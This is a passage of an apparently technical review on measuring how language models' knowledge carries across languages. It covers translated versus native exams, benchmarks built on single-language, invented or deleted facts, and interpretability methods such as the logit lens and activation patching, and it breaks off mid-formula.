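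Thellmann and colleagues also estimated how much of each test depends on local knowledge, using a labelling scheme from Global MMLU, a 2025 version of MMLU in 42 languages. Its annotators recorded whether answering a question required knowledge of a culture, a region or a dialect. A question counts as culturally agnostic if more than half of its annotators said it required none of these, and as culturally sensitive otherwise. By this rule, 27.8% of the 2,850 labelled MMLU questions are culturally sensitive. The label does not show whether a question concerns a place where the test's language is spoken. A sensitive question in the Danish citizenship exam concerns Denmark, while one in the Danish translation of MMLU may concern the United States.

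GPT-5.2 labelled the native tests. On a sample of 500 questions, it found 96% of those that at least two of three human annotators had called sensitive. On questions from Global MMLU, it found only 62%. While the team was developing the instructions, the model repeatedly missed American context that a question only implied, for example by using miles or dollars. An evaluator who uses a language model to remove American material from a translated exam will therefore probably leave some in.

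The team first compared the rankings, using Kendall's tau. This measure takes the models two at a time, which gives 406 pairs for 29 models. A pair agrees if the same model is ahead on both tests, and disagrees if the lead changes. Leaving ties aside,

tau = (agreeing pairs − disagreeing pairs) / all pairs.

Identical rankings give a tau of 1, reversed rankings give −1, and unrelated rankings give about 0. The study used tau-b, which corrects for ties. Skolprov and the Swedish MMLU had a tau of 0.89, so only about 22 of the 406 pairs were ordered differently. For SwedishFacts, tau was 0.51, so about 100 pairs were ordered differently.

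A high tau may show only that a model with 70 billion parameters beats one with 1 billion at almost anything. To check for this, the team fitted two regression equations for each pairing:

1. native score = *a* + *b*₁ × log(model size) + *b*₂ × reading score
2. native score = *a* + *b*₁ × log(model size) + *b*₂ × reading score + *b*₃ × translated MMLU score

The reading score comes from Belebele, a comprehension test that gives a passage containing the answer with each question, so it measures skill in the language more than stored knowledge. R² is the share of the variation in the models' native scores that an equation accounts for. If the second equation has a clearly higher R² than the first, translated exam scores help predict native scores beyond what size and reading skill can predict.

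| Native test | Culturally sensitive | Kendall's tau | R² from size and reading | R² added by translated MMLU | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skolprov (Swedish) | 14% | 0.89 | .856 | .128 | robust |
| Exam-ET (Estonian) | 45% | 0.88 | .954 | .024 | robust |
| INCLUDE (Lithuanian) | 69% | 0.87 | .890 | .076 | robust |
| NRK-Quiz (Norwegian) | 86% | 0.85 | .934 | .041 | robust |
| DanishCitizenTest | 95% | 0.82 | .951 | .009 | marginal |
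| INCLUDE (Estonian) | 17% | 0.72 | .818 | .059 | marginal |
| SwedishFacts | 98% | 0.51 | .353 | .035 | none |

A result counted as robust only if it was statistically significant, held up when the 29 models were repeatedly resampled at random, and remained significant when each of 17 model families was left out in turn. Skolprov had the largest gain, with a 95% interval from .038 to .253. Among models of equal size and reading skill, each extra point on the Swedish MMLU was associated with about 1.06 extra points on Skolprov. The gain for SwedishFacts was not significant (*p* = .242), meaning that a useless predictor would produce a gain at least as large about a quarter of the time.

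The added R² is hard to compare across rows because the first equation leaves different amounts of variation to explain. On Exam-ET, size and reading skill already explained 95% of the variation, and the translated score added .024, about half of what was left. On SwedishFacts, the translated score added .035, but this was only about a twentieth of the 65% that size and reading skill left unexplained. On Skolprov, the translated score explained almost nine tenths of the remainder.

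Thellmann and colleagues conclude that a translated exam is a better substitute when its content overlaps with the native one. This is plausible because MMLU includes plenty of medicine and mathematics but wasn't designed to cover Swedish celebrities. They also note that SwedishFacts is the only open-answer test, so its format could explain its result instead. The Danish citizenship exam is some evidence that content matters, because it is almost as local and uses multiple-choice questions, yet still showed very little gain.

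Other results fit less well. In NRK-Quiz, 86% of the questions are culturally sensitive and the result was robust, while in the Estonian part of INCLUDE, 17% are and the result was marginal. The Estonian part has just 224 questions, and the added noise in its scores may fully explain this. Seven pairings are too few to settle the matter, but the share of culturally sensitive questions is a poor guide to robustness on its own.

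Even the strong result for Skolprov has limited uses. The same five models ranked highest on Skolprov and on the Swedish MMLU, but only one model was in the top three on both. A translated exam could therefore help a Swedish hospital choose a good shortlist, but it might not identify the best model. The study also doesn't report scores on the licensing questions separately from those on the mathematics questions, and none of its native tests is a law or finance exam.

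More fundamentally, rankings and regressions do not reveal a loss that all models share. If every model scored 20 points lower on the native exam than on the translated one, tau would be 1 and the translated score would predict the native score perfectly. Thellmann and colleagues cite evidence that drops of this size occur. In MultiLoKo, a 2025 set of locally sourced questions in 31 languages, scores on local and translated questions differed by more than 20 points for some models and languages. A hospital that needs to know whether a model would pass the Swedish pharmacists' exam therefore has to test it on that exam.

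### Translating native questions into English

Evaluators can also translate native questions into English. For *MultiNRC*, Fabbri, Mares and colleagues (2025) had native speakers write 1,055 reasoning questions in French, Spanish and Chinese, and human translators produced English versions of 580 of them. In one Spanish question, a traveller needs flight dates for a trip to Cancún that includes the Día de la Candelaria in 2026 and two full weekends at the beach. Answering it requires knowing that the festival falls on 2 February and then working with the calendar. The team left puns and grammar puzzles untranslated because they would make no sense in English.

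As with the Arabic exams in MedAraBench, translation errors count against English here, so they can't explain a better English score. The team tested 14 models, all from mid-2025 or earlier, and found these average changes in accuracy when the questions were in English:

| Type of question | French | Spanish | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics involving local facts | +1.0 points | +19.1 points | +12.5 points |
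| Culture and tradition | −5.0 points | +3.5 points | +1.4 points |

The large gains for Spanish and Chinese mathematics suggest that models knew facts about Spanish- and Chinese-speaking countries but used them more reliably in English. Fabbri and colleagues reached the same view from individual cases. They think the cultural questions gained little because those questions depend on obscure details that the models often did not know in any language. These gains are averages, and individual models varied widely. On Spanish mathematics, DeepSeek-R1-0528 gained 33.0 points, while Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 0.9, or one question out of 106.

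The way the team selected questions may have inflated the gains. They kept a question only if at least three of five leading models failed it in its original language. This favoured questions that models failed because of their Spanish wording, and no matching filter favoured questions that were hard in English. The filter can't explain all of the gains, since it also applied to French mathematics, where English helped very little. Translators can also make a question easier by explaining a local term. A French *viager* is a house sale in which the buyer pays the seller a regular sum until the seller dies, and an English version that explains this gives away part of the answer.

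Translating exam questions in both directions lets researchers estimate the effect of the language separately from the advantage of original wording. Let *L* be the number of points a model loses because the language is Swedish, and *O* the number it gains when a question is in its original wording. On English questions translated into Swedish, the English score is higher than the Swedish score by *L* + *O*. On Swedish questions translated into English, it is higher by *L* − *O*. If these differences are 8 and 2 points, *L* is their average, 5, and *O* is half the gap between them, 3. This assumes that both effects are the same size in the two sets of questions, which is more reasonable for anatomy than for law. If models also recall Swedish facts better in Swedish, *O* includes that advantage too.

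### Matching the questions to the claim

The choice of questions should follow from what the evaluator wants to claim:

| Claim to test | Questions to use | Main precaution |
|---|---|---|
| The model loses general medical knowledge in Swedish | English questions translated into Swedish | Have experts check the translation |
| The model is good enough for Swedish pharmacists, or better than a rival | A native Swedish pharmacy exam | Don't compare the score with one from a different English exam |
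| The model knows Swedish rules but recalls them better in English | Native Swedish questions translated into English | Don't explain local terms or select questions that models failed in Swedish |
| Swedish itself lowers the score, wherever the questions come from | Both sets, each translated into the other language | Match the subjects and the difficulty |

If no native exam exists, a translated one is a reasonable way to shortlist models, provided its subjects overlap with the work the models will do. None of these designs shows whether a model would pick the right country's law without being told. LEXam, for example, instructs models to assume Swiss law on open questions unless the question indicates otherwise. Testing that choice requires questions aligned across several legal systems.

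## Telling missing knowledge from knowledge the model cannot reach

On HealMed's medical questions, GPT-5.4 scored only 0.7 points lower in Thai than in English. It may have learned the medicine from English text and applied it in Thai, or it may have read enough Thai text to learn the same facts separately. The difference matters when only English-language journals have described a new drug, because a model could then answer a doctor's questions in Thai only by using what it learned in English.

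Large gaps are just as ambiguous. Suppose models A and B both answer 80 of 100 medical questions correctly in English and 60 in Turkish. Model A was trained on Turkish texts covering those 60 facts and carried nothing over from English. Model B was trained on no Turkish medical texts and carried over 60 of the 80 facts it had learned in English. Both models lack 20 of the facts and fail to reach another 20 in Turkish, but further training on English medical texts would improve only model B's Turkish answers.

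To tell missing knowledge from knowledge a model cannot reach, an evaluator has to know which language each fact came from. *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (2026) uses one measure for facts from text in another language and another for facts that also appear in text in the language of the question. It is hard to find out what text a model was trained on, so researchers have chosen facts that seem to be recorded in only one language, invented facts, and deleted real facts from the training text.

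### Facts documented in one language only

Tobias Meister usually dubs Brad Pitt into German. Goldman, Shaham and colleagues (*ECLeKTic*, 2025) compared twelve language editions of Wikipedia and found an article on Meister only in the German one. They assumed that a model's training text would cover such a topic repeatedly in German and rarely, if at all, in the other languages. A correct answer in Japanese to a question about Meister should then depend on knowledge from German text.

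To build their test, also called ECLeKTic, they sampled 100 articles per language that had at least 100 views in 2023 and no counterpart in the other eleven editions. Gemini drafted a question from the opening sentences of each article. Annotators then dropped questions about science or general knowledge and added context that foreign readers would need. For example, they changed a Hebrew question about the television series "Survivor" to specify the Israeli adaptation. The team machine-translated the remaining 384 questions into the other eleven languages, and people checked the translations.

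ECLeKTic reports two scores. Overall success is the share of all questions that a model answers correctly in both the source and the target language. The transfer score is the same share among only the questions the model answers correctly in the source language, so it is the same measure as the overlap in the MedAraBench example. In early 2025, Gemini 2.0 Pro had the highest overall success, 41.6%, with a transfer score of 65.0%. Gemini 2.5 Pro soon scored 52.6% and 77.0%, according to a blog post also titled *ECLeKTic* (Goldman and Shaham, 2025).

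An experiment with hints suggested that some of the failures involved facts the model had stored. Without hints, Gemini 2.0 Flash had a transfer score of 62.3%. The score rose to 70.0% when the prompt named the language the fact came from, and to 75.8% when it gave the title of the original article. The name of a language reveals few answers, so most of the gain from naming it probably came from knowledge already in the weights. With the source text in the prompt, the score reached 96.0%, which shows that the model could understand nearly all the translated questions and express the answers.

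Bajpai, Briakou and colleagues tested newer models in *Are Multilingual Models Improving?* (June 2026) and also found a problem with the transfer score. Suppose a model answers a question correctly in 3 out of 10 attempts, whatever the language. When it is right in the source language, it still has only a 30% chance of being right in the target language, so its transfer score for that question is 30%. If a model's success rates across questions were spread evenly from 0 to 1, it would score only 67% despite having no language gap.

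Their alternative, the hardness adjusted transfer (HAT) score, corrects for this. For each question, let *s* be the share of ten attempts that are right in the source language, and *t* the average share in the other languages. Summing over all questions,

transfer score = Σ*st* / Σ*s*

HAT score = Σ*st* / Σ*s*²

The HAT score is the slope of the best-fitting line through zero when *t* is plotted against *s*. If *t* equals *s* on every question, the HAT score is 100%, however hard the questions are. In the table below, source accuracy is the reported target accuracy plus the reported gap.

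| ECLeKTic results (%) | Source accuracy | Target accuracy | Transfer score | HAT score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 68.5 | 60.5 | 78.0 | 84.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.5 | 45.2 | 67.0 | 73.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.8 | 44.1 | 70.0 | 74.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50.9 | 44.5 | 66.0 | 81.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning off | 42.7 | 29.4 | 44.9 | 60.4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 27.8 | 25.4 | 61.0 | 82.2 |
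| GPT-OSS-20B | 19.6 | 18.0 | 53.5 | 80.1 |

GPT-OSS-120B and Gemini 3 Flash have similar HAT scores, although Gemini answers more than twice as many questions correctly in the source language. GPT-OSS-120B therefore fails mostly because it lacks the facts. Claude Opus 4.7 has learned about twice as many facts as GPT-OSS-120B but loses a larger share of them when the language changes. Each model ran at its default reasoning setting, so part of the difference between companies' models may come from how much they reasoned.

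Turning on reasoning raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy by 8 points in the source languages and by 15 points in the target languages. Reasoning adds no facts to the weights, so without it the model was failing to retrieve facts it had stored, especially in the target languages.

ECLeKTic's weak point is that it uses Wikipedia as a stand-in for training text that outsiders can't see. A topic without an English Wikipedia article may still appear on many English web pages. *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Gaps via Response Variance* (Piratla, Jain and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a Hindi question about Pavagadh, a place name that also occurs on English and Korean pages. Gemini 2.0 Pro's average transfer score was 78.6% for facts from Hindi Wikipedia but 59.6% for questions translated into Hindi. Facts from Hindi sources may transfer unusually well, or the model may have learned many of them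 from Indian websites written in English.

The questions and answers have also been public in all twelve languages since 2025, so newer models may have trained on them. Both problems would make transfer look better than it is. However, Piratla and colleagues found that the number of languages in which a name appeared on the web poorly predicted the number in which a model answered correctly, so stray web pages probably don't explain most of the successes.

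### Invented facts taught in one language

An evaluator can be sure that a model has never read about people who don't exist. For their benchmark CLKT_X, Lasik, Dušek and Lango (2026), in *Assessing Cross-lingual Knowledge Conductivity in LLMs*, invented 400 people with Polish names and gave each one a year of birth, a year of death and a home city. To test transfer from English to Japanese, for example, they

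1. fine-tuned a model on English questions and answers about all 400 people,
2. included Japanese questions and answers about 200 of them in the same training, so that the model also learned the form of the task in Japanese,
3. stopped when the model answered 90% of a set of validation questions correctly,
4. asked it in Japanese about the other 200 people, whose details it had seen only in English.

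The models had at most 8 billion parameters. Without special training to align the languages, the best score was 46.75%, which Llama 3 8B (a 2024 model) achieved from English to French. The same model scored 14.92% from English to Japanese.

| Llama 3 8B, taught in English | All questions | Years | Cities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked in French | 46.75% | 37.10% | 66.10% |
| Asked in Italian | 46.05% | 40.25% | 57.65% |
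| Asked in Polish | 27.90% | 18.27% | 47.15% |
| Asked in Chinese | 26.55% | 18.38% | 42.90% |
| Asked in Japanese | 14.92% | 8.75% | 27.25% |

The city scores are higher partly because there were only 20 cities, so guessing gets 5% right, while years are much harder to guess. But years need no translation, and the model still failed on more than 90% of them in Japanese.

CLKT_X also contains questions about real people, and the same model seems to carry nearly all of its knowledge of them from English into Japanese. It answered 52.25% correctly in English and 47.83% in Japanese, and 93.56% of its correct English answers were also correct in Japanese. The results for invented people suggest that the model learned many of the real facts from text in more than one language, in which case these figures overstate how much knowledge transfers.

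The comparison is imperfect because the model learned about real people from varied pretraining text, but about invented people from ten question templates per type of fact. Knowledge learned from so few templates may stay tied to the English wording. The set-up also affects the score. The same Llama model scored only 7% from English to French on CLiKA, an older test that also required models to translate invented names. The low scores aren't a fixed limit either, since extra training on aligned English and Polish text raised the smaller Llama 3.2 3B from 27.52% to 47.67% in Polish.

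The published confidence intervals are also too narrow, because they were calculated as if the 6,000 test questions were independent. The questions cover only 600 facts, in ten wordings each. The published margin for the French score is about 1.3 points, but it would be about 4 points if the wording made no difference to the answers. The difference between the French and Japanese scores is far larger than 4 points.

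To see what happens when models learn facts in the usual way, Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, put invented facts into the pretraining text. One fact was that a company called Cultramive sells silver-plated bicycles. The team wrote varied documents about 2,048 such facts and trained bilingual models from scratch. Each fact appeared about 0, 20, 100 or 1,000 times in each language, in every combination. For English and Arabic, they then fitted the equation

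accuracy in English = *a* + *b*₁ × English exposures + *b*₂ × Arabic exposures

The ratio *b*₂/*b*₁ measures how much reading a fact once in Arabic helps a model answer in English, relative to reading it once in English. Averaged over both directions, the ratio was 0.9% for an English–Arabic model with 360 million parameters and 1.9% for an English–Russian model of the same size. At 0.9%, a model would have to read a fact about 110 times in one language to gain as much as from one reading in the language it answers in. With 7 billion parameters, the average rose to 5.9%, or about 17 readings.

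A straight line only approximates how models learn, since each further reading adds less than the one before. The training text also contained no parallel documents, while ordinary web text includes some translations that could help a model connect two languages. Even so, these models became fluent in both languages but transferred almost none of the facts between them.

### Facts deleted from the Persian training text

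Real facts are harder to control than invented ones, but they come with the names and associations found in practice. For *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) removed selected facts from Persian text, then continued pretraining an English model with 572 million parameters on about 60 billion tokens of the edited text. Their SIFT resource contains 500 facts, each with a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Albert Einstein, place of death, Princeton).

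They trained separate models on the full Persian text and on four altered versions:

- Co-occurrence removal deletes sentences that mention both the subject and the object, here Einstein and Princeton. This took out 0.61% of the Persian tokens.
- Subject removal deletes every sentence that mentions Einstein, which took out 8.50%.
- Subject replacement puts neutral sentences in their place, so the model still sees Einstein's name in Persian but learns nothing relevant.
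- Random removal deletes 7.79% of the text but keeps every sentence that mentions a subject or an object from the list. It shows whether having less text is enough to lower the scores.

In the test, the model chose between five versions of a sentence, such as "Albert Einstein passed away in Princeton" and the same sentence with Berlin instead. If the wrong answers, or distractors, were random cities such as Paris, Tokyo and Lima, a model could identify an Iranian poet's birthplace by picking the only Iranian city, without knowing anything about the poet. The hard distractors would all be other Iranian cities.

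| Results with hard distractors | All facts, in Persian | Facts it got right in English | Facts it got wrong in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| No Persian training | 26.0% | 27.5% | 24.1% |
| Full Persian text | 46.6% | 59.7% | 32.1% |
| Co-occurrence removal | 40.0% | 48.9% | 30.1% |
| Subject removal | 32.4% | 39.9% | 24.4% |
| Subject replacement | 28.0% | 35.6% | 19.7% |
| Random removal | 47.2% | 61.6% | 30.1% |

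The middle column of percentages is the transfer score, the share of facts the model got right in English for which it also chose correctly in Persian. After subject removal it was 39.9% (103 of 258). Oji and colleagues compare their results with a floor of 26.0%, the overall Persian accuracy of the model that had no Persian training. That model's own transfer score, 27.5%, is the fairer comparison.

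This leaves about 12 points that may be due to transfer, with a 95% interval of very roughly 4 to 20 points. If the model did no better than the English-only model on facts it didn't carry over, it carried over about 17% of the facts it got right in English. Training on the full Persian text raised the transfer score by another 20 points, so direct exposure in Persian contributed more than transfer did.

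With co-occurrence removal, which deletes every sentence that links a fact's subject and object, the transfer score was still 48.9%. The model could apparently learn a fact from neighbouring sentences even when no single sentence stated it. ECLeKTic may have the same problem, because a missing Wikipedia article excludes much less text than co-occurrence removal does.

Subject removal deletes the Persian spelling of the name along with the facts, so the model may know where Einstein died but fail to recognise his name in Persian script. If this were the main problem, subject replacement should have helped, but it made the results worse. When the team phrased the test as questions and answers, however, replacement scored 2.9 points higher than removal, so the experiment doesn't settle whether unrecognised names are the main problem.

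Facts about subjects that were common in English transferred better. After subject removal, the transfer score was near the floor for subjects that appeared fewer than 1,000 times in the English text, and 46% to 51% for those that appeared between 100,000 and 10 million times. The score was 41.5% for facts about globally known subjects and 25.0% for facts about subjects rooted in the Persian-speaking world. The 25.0% is only about 6 out of 24 facts, because the model got so few right in English. With random distractors, the Persian-world score rose to 55.2%, which shows how easily a test can count a guess based on a name as knowledge.

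### Shared script and unfamiliar names

Persian and English have no letters in common, which may partly explain these low scores. Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn (2026) argue in *Large Reasoning Models Struggle to Transfer Parametric Knowledge Across Scripts* that script is the main obstacle. They tested five open reasoning models from 2025, with 30 to 235 billion parameters, on ECLeKTic and MultiLoKo. MultiLoKo has 500 local questions per language. Human translators translated the questions from the 30 non-English languages into English, and the English questions into those 30 languages.

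The team fitted a regression to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly:

chance of a correct answer = *a* + *b*₁ × reading score + *b*₂ × same script + *b*₃ × same family + *b*₄ × same language

The last three variables are 1 if the source and target languages match in that respect and 0 otherwise. The equation also adjusted for the model and the source language. The reading score was again the Belebele score in the target language. Sharing a script added 12.1 points on ECLeKTic and 13.3 on MultiLoKo. Sharing a language family, or even being the same language, had no statistically significant effect beyond that. On this evidence, a German fact is about as accessible in Italian as in German if the model reads both equally well.

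"Same script" here mostly means the Latin alphabet. Seven of ECLeKTic's twelve languages use it, and every translated question in MultiLoKo goes into or out of English. The best evidence that the alphabet matters more than language family is Indonesian. It is unrelated to the European languages in ECLeKTic, yet Gemini 2.0 Pro transferred facts between Indonesian and those languages about as well as it did among the European languages themselves. Translation could account for some of the effect, since rare names often have no agreed spelling in another script and a translated question may be unclear even to a person.

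Gaber and colleagues tested a possible mechanism by making two copies of English with the same words and grammar but different token numbers, as if they had no characters in common. Even in a model with 7 billion parameters, a fact learned in one copy was of no measurable use in the other. Separate tokens were enough to block transfer without any difference in grammar or culture. When the team made matching tokens share half of their embedding (the list of numbers that represents a token inside the model), reading a fact in one copy became 82.7% as useful for the other copy as reading it there.

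However, script can't be the whole explanation. In CLKT_X, Llama 3 8B scored hardly better in Polish than in Chinese, although Polish uses the Latin alphabet. The type of task matters too. Bajpai and colleagues found that HAT scores on ECLeKTic averaged 79.1 between languages with the same script and 61.7 between languages with different scripts. Script made almost no difference on school mathematics or a shortened version of MMLU-ProX, tests that depend more on concepts and reasoning than on recalling a fact about a particular name.

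Models may fail to reach knowledge in another language because they don't connect a name with its form in the original language. Bandarkar and colleagues started a model's reasoning with a sentence giving the key name from the question in its original language, and compared this with the same opening without the name. Averaged over three models, including the name raised accuracy on ECLeKTic by 2.1 points when the source and target scripts differed and by 0.5 points when they matched. The raw accuracy gap between the two groups shrank from about 6.5 points to 5, so most of it remained.

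Piratla and colleagues found a much larger effect when they put the original names into the translated questions, which closed 60% to 70% of the gap for Gemini 2.0 models. They tested older models and changed the question itself, so the two results don't conflict, but they leave a wide range for how much of the gap is due to names. The names in CLKT_X keep their Polish spelling in every language, yet transfer into Japanese was still poor, so a familiar spelling is evidently not always enough for a model to retrieve the fact attached to it.

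### Answers that vary from one attempt to the next

A single wrong answer doesn't show whether the model would give the same one again. Piratla and colleagues argue that much of the gap between languages comes from variance, meaning that a model's answers are more scattered in the target language. The alternative is bias, where the answers cluster around something wrong. One ECLeKTic question asks when the Indian organisation Kreeda Bharati was established, and the answer is 1992. Imagine two models that always get this right in Hindi but give these answers when asked ten times in Hebrew:

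| | Ten answers in Hebrew | Correct | Most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| High variance | 1985, 1988, 1990, 1992, 1992, 1992, 1992, 1994, 1997, 1998 | 4 of 10 | 1992 |
| Bias | 1978 six times, 1992 four times | 4 of 10 | 1978 |

Both models are right 40% of the time, so asking once can't distinguish them. Taking the most common of ten answers makes the first model right and the second wrong. If this voting makes the source-language and target-language answers agree, the problem was variance, and the model could already produce the correct answer.

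The team sampled ten answers per question from each of five models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, in the source and target languages. As the number of samples increased, the answers in the two languages became more similar. With all ten combined, answers in the two languages were statistically indistinguishable on about 90% of ECLeKTic questions. On a multiple-choice test with answer options in mixed languages, the estimate was about 95%. Agreement was also higher on questions that a model answered consistently in the source language.

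Lowering a model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its output is, isn't a substitute for repeated sampling. At the default temperature, Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers to the Kreeda Bharati question averaged 1991.7, give or take 8.4 years. At a temperature of zero, it always answered 1986, which is wrong.

In another experiment, the team added translations of the question into five other languages to each prompt, none of them in the source language's script. This narrowed the gap between source and target accuracy from 10.9 to 3.1 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 6.0 to 3.4 for GPT-5. They interpret this as further evidence for variance. But the translations also gave the models several spellings of each name, so the improvement could have come from the models recognising names better.

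The 90% figure covers all questions, including the many that don't contribute to the gap because the model gets them right in both languages or wrong in both. Source and target accuracy differed by only 4 to 13 points in these models, so the remaining 10% of questions could still account for much of the difference. Some of those questions were mistranslated. For example, a festival called "Rock Basement" became "Rock Cellar" in Chinese.

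The results for questions about years are more direct because they compare accuracy. After ten samples, the gap was no longer statistically significant in three of four models. But that subset has only about 70 original questions, so a modest gap could have gone undetected.

Variance also describes the errors without explaining them, and Piratla and colleagues leave the cause open. Variance does fit well with the evidence on scripts and names. A model that only half recognises a name would spread its answers over several possibilities, and the right one might still be the most common. But voting can't recover an answer that the model hardly ever gives, so it wouldn't help with the facts in SIFT that a small model never retrieves in Persian.

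### From biographies to medicine and law

ECLeKTic deliberately leaves out science, CLKT_X consists of biographies, and SIFT covers facts such as capitals, occupations and birthplaces. Most of these facts attach an arbitrary detail to a name, so a model cannot infer them from anything else it has learned. Much of medicine can be inferred from related knowledge. For example, a model that has learned how ibuprofen blocks certain enzymes can infer why it may irritate the stomach, and textbooks explain this in many languages. Results on trivia therefore probably overstate how much widely taught medicine a model loses between languages.

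The scores of Bajpai and colleagues support this. Gemini 3 Flash had a HAT score of 84.6 on ECLeKTic but 98.8 on the shortened MMLU-ProX. However, nobody controlled where the models learned the MMLU-ProX material. They may have read it in several languages or trained on the test questions, so near-equal scores are weak evidence that knowledge transferred from English.

Country-specific rules look much more like trivia. A model can't work out through legal reasoning that an employee in Germany has three weeks to challenge a dismissal. The rule belongs to a statute with a German name, and most of the text about it is in German. Results on rare facts are therefore a better guide here, and they suggest that a model may fail to recall a deadline when asked in Turkish, even if it gives the deadline correctly in German. The same applies to tax thresholds, reporting dates and the brand names of medicines.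 This is an inference from similar kinds of facts, since none of these controlled experiments included professional rules.

The exact percentages from the small models shouldn't be applied to the large ones that professionals use. Size has helped in some experiments and not in others. In Gaber and colleagues' experiments, the value of reading a fact in another language rose from 0.9% at 360 million parameters to 5.9% at 7 billion. In the Qwen 2.5 family, Goldman and colleagues found little improvement in the transfer score beyond 14 billion. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7, which are much stronger models, still had the problem in the first half of 2026, but they lost only 8 to 10 points on ECLeKTic.

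Evaluators can't delete facts from a commercial model's training text, but they can borrow parts of these designs. They could ask about the dismissal deadline ten times in German and ten times in Turkish, naming Germany in both. If the model rarely answers three weeks in either language, it has probably never learned the rule. If it always does so in German but only sometimes in Turkish, it has stored the rule but doesn't reliably retrieve it when asked in Turkish. Evaluators could then add the statute's German name, the Kündigungsschutzgesetz, to the Turkish question to see whether an unfamiliar name caused the errors. Finally, they could put the text of the statute in the prompt. If the model still answers incorrectly, it is misreading the Turkish question or the German text, or the question is mistranslated.

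## Finding where inside the model the answer is lost

With a commercial model, an evaluator can only change the question and compare the answers. Open models such as Llama, Gemma and Mistral Small come with their weights, so researchers can also examine the calculation that turns a question into an answer. If a model answers a medical question correctly in English but not in Arabic, they can look for the point where the two calculations start to differ.

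A language model processes text in a series of layers (Mistral-Small-3.2-24B has 40). For every token, the model keeps a list of several thousand numbers, called the hidden state, and each layer adds to these numbers. A layer can draw on the hidden states of earlier tokens, so the state at the last token gathers information from the whole question. After the last layer, the model converts that state into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. In a multiple-choice test, the most probable token should be the letter of an answer.

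### An English route through the middle layers

The logit lens takes a hidden state from an earlier layer and applies the model's final conversion from hidden state to token probabilities. This shows roughly which token the model would produce if it stopped at that layer. *Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024) used the method on Llama 2. When a prompt asked for the French word "fleur" in Chinese, for example, the middle layers favoured the English word before the last layers switched to Chinese. The team concluded that the model's concepts lie closer to English words than to words in other languages, not that the model translates the question into English before working on it.

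In *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) found the same pattern in longer texts. When Llama 3.1 70B continued a French sentence about a boat on a lake, "water", "lake" and "sun" appeared in its middle layers before it wrote "eau", "lac" and "soleil". Grammatical words such as "du" did not appear in English first. Of the four open models tested, Aya-23-35B (trained on 23 languages) relied on English least and Gemma-2-27B (trained mainly on English) relied on it most.

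A later experiment changed the hidden states instead of only decoding them. Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, took sentences that Gemma-3-4B translated well in one pair of languages and badly in another. They copied the hidden state at the last token from the good run into the bad one, one layer at a time. At layer 16 of 34, the copied state could switch the output to English, and a state from a different sentence worked just as well. The copied state carried the content of its own sentence only from layer 17 onward. Switching the output to a language other than English mostly did not work until layers 22 to 24, and succeeded in fewer than half of cases. Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B showed the same order at different layers.

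English isn't the intermediate language of every model. *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* (2025) cites evidence that models trained heavily on Japanese default to Japanese. *Cross-lingual Collapse* (2025) summarises Anthropic's work on Claude 3.5 Haiku, which found language-neutral circuits alongside language-specific ones. It is also unclear how much a steady internal language matters. *Do LLMs Need to Think in One Language?* (2025) tried to disrupt it with long passages in other languages, and found that models which kept to one language were not always more accurate. But two of its three models answered almost none of the Japanese and Chinese questions on geography and culture correctly, so those results could hardly have shown an effect.

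English-like middle layers do not make English the best language for every question. Kang and Kim (2025), in *LLMs Are Globally Multilingual Yet Locally Monolingual*, machine-translated local exam questions into English. All four models scored lower in English than in the original Chinese or Korean. GPT-4o mini fell from 69.6% to 62.1% on the Korean questions. Translation errors may explain part of the loss. Results on the Arabic questions were mixed, with Mistral Small and Llama 3.1 70B scoring higher in English.

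If a model does route knowledge through English, it can lose the answer at more than one stage. In *Paths Not Taken*, Lu, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) asked Llama-3.2-3B for simple facts, such as a country's main religion, in five languages other than English. The model answered 21.3% correctly. In 21.7% of the errors, the correct English word ranked first in the logit lens around layer 21 of 28, but the model never turned it into the right word in the target language. In the other 78.3%, the correct English word never ranked first.

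Lu and colleagues then calculated a fixed list of numbers from the difference between recalling a fact and translating a word, and added it to the hidden state to push the model towards translation. This raised the share of correct English answers that the model converted into the target language from 39.6% to 67.7%. Chinese, Japanese and Korean gained most, which fits the earlier evidence that a change of script hinders transfer. A further adjustment to strengthen recall brought the average gain in accuracy to 19 points, so the model had also stored the facts behind at least some of its other errors.

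### Decoding, swapping and comparing hidden states

*Bridging the English-Arabic Medical Knowledge Gap*, published in August 2026, used three such tools on the exam questions in MedAraBench. When asked which cancer results from an exchange between chromosomes 8 and 14, a model might choose the correct answer in English (B, Burkitt lymphoma) but the wrong one in Arabic (A, mantle cell lymphoma).

The tuned lens is a refinement of the logit lens, which often produces nonsense in early layers because their hidden states are not yet in the format the final conversion expects. Researchers therefore train a small correction for each layer, leaving the model itself unchanged. If *h* is the hidden state at layer ℓ and *W* is the model's own output matrix, the provisional probabilities are

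*p*ℓ = softmax(*W*(*A*ℓ*h* + *b*ℓ)),

where softmax turns scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Training sets *A*ℓ and *b*ℓ so that these probabilities match the model's final ones as closely as possible. The researcher can then plot the probability of B after every layer of the Arabic run.

Activation patching tests what happens when the Arabic run continues from an English hidden state:

1. Run the English question and save the hidden state after each layer, usually at the last token.
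2. Run the Arabic question as far as a chosen layer.
3. Replace its hidden state with the English one from the same layer.
4. Let the remaining layers finish, and record the probability of B.
5. Repeat for every layer.

A common way to score the result is

recovery = (patched − Arabic) / (English − Arabic).

If B has a probability of 0.60 in English, 0.20 in Arabic and 0.52 after patching, recovery is 80%.

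The remaining tool, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far apart the two runs' provisional predictions are at a given layer. Summing over every token *t* in the vocabulary,

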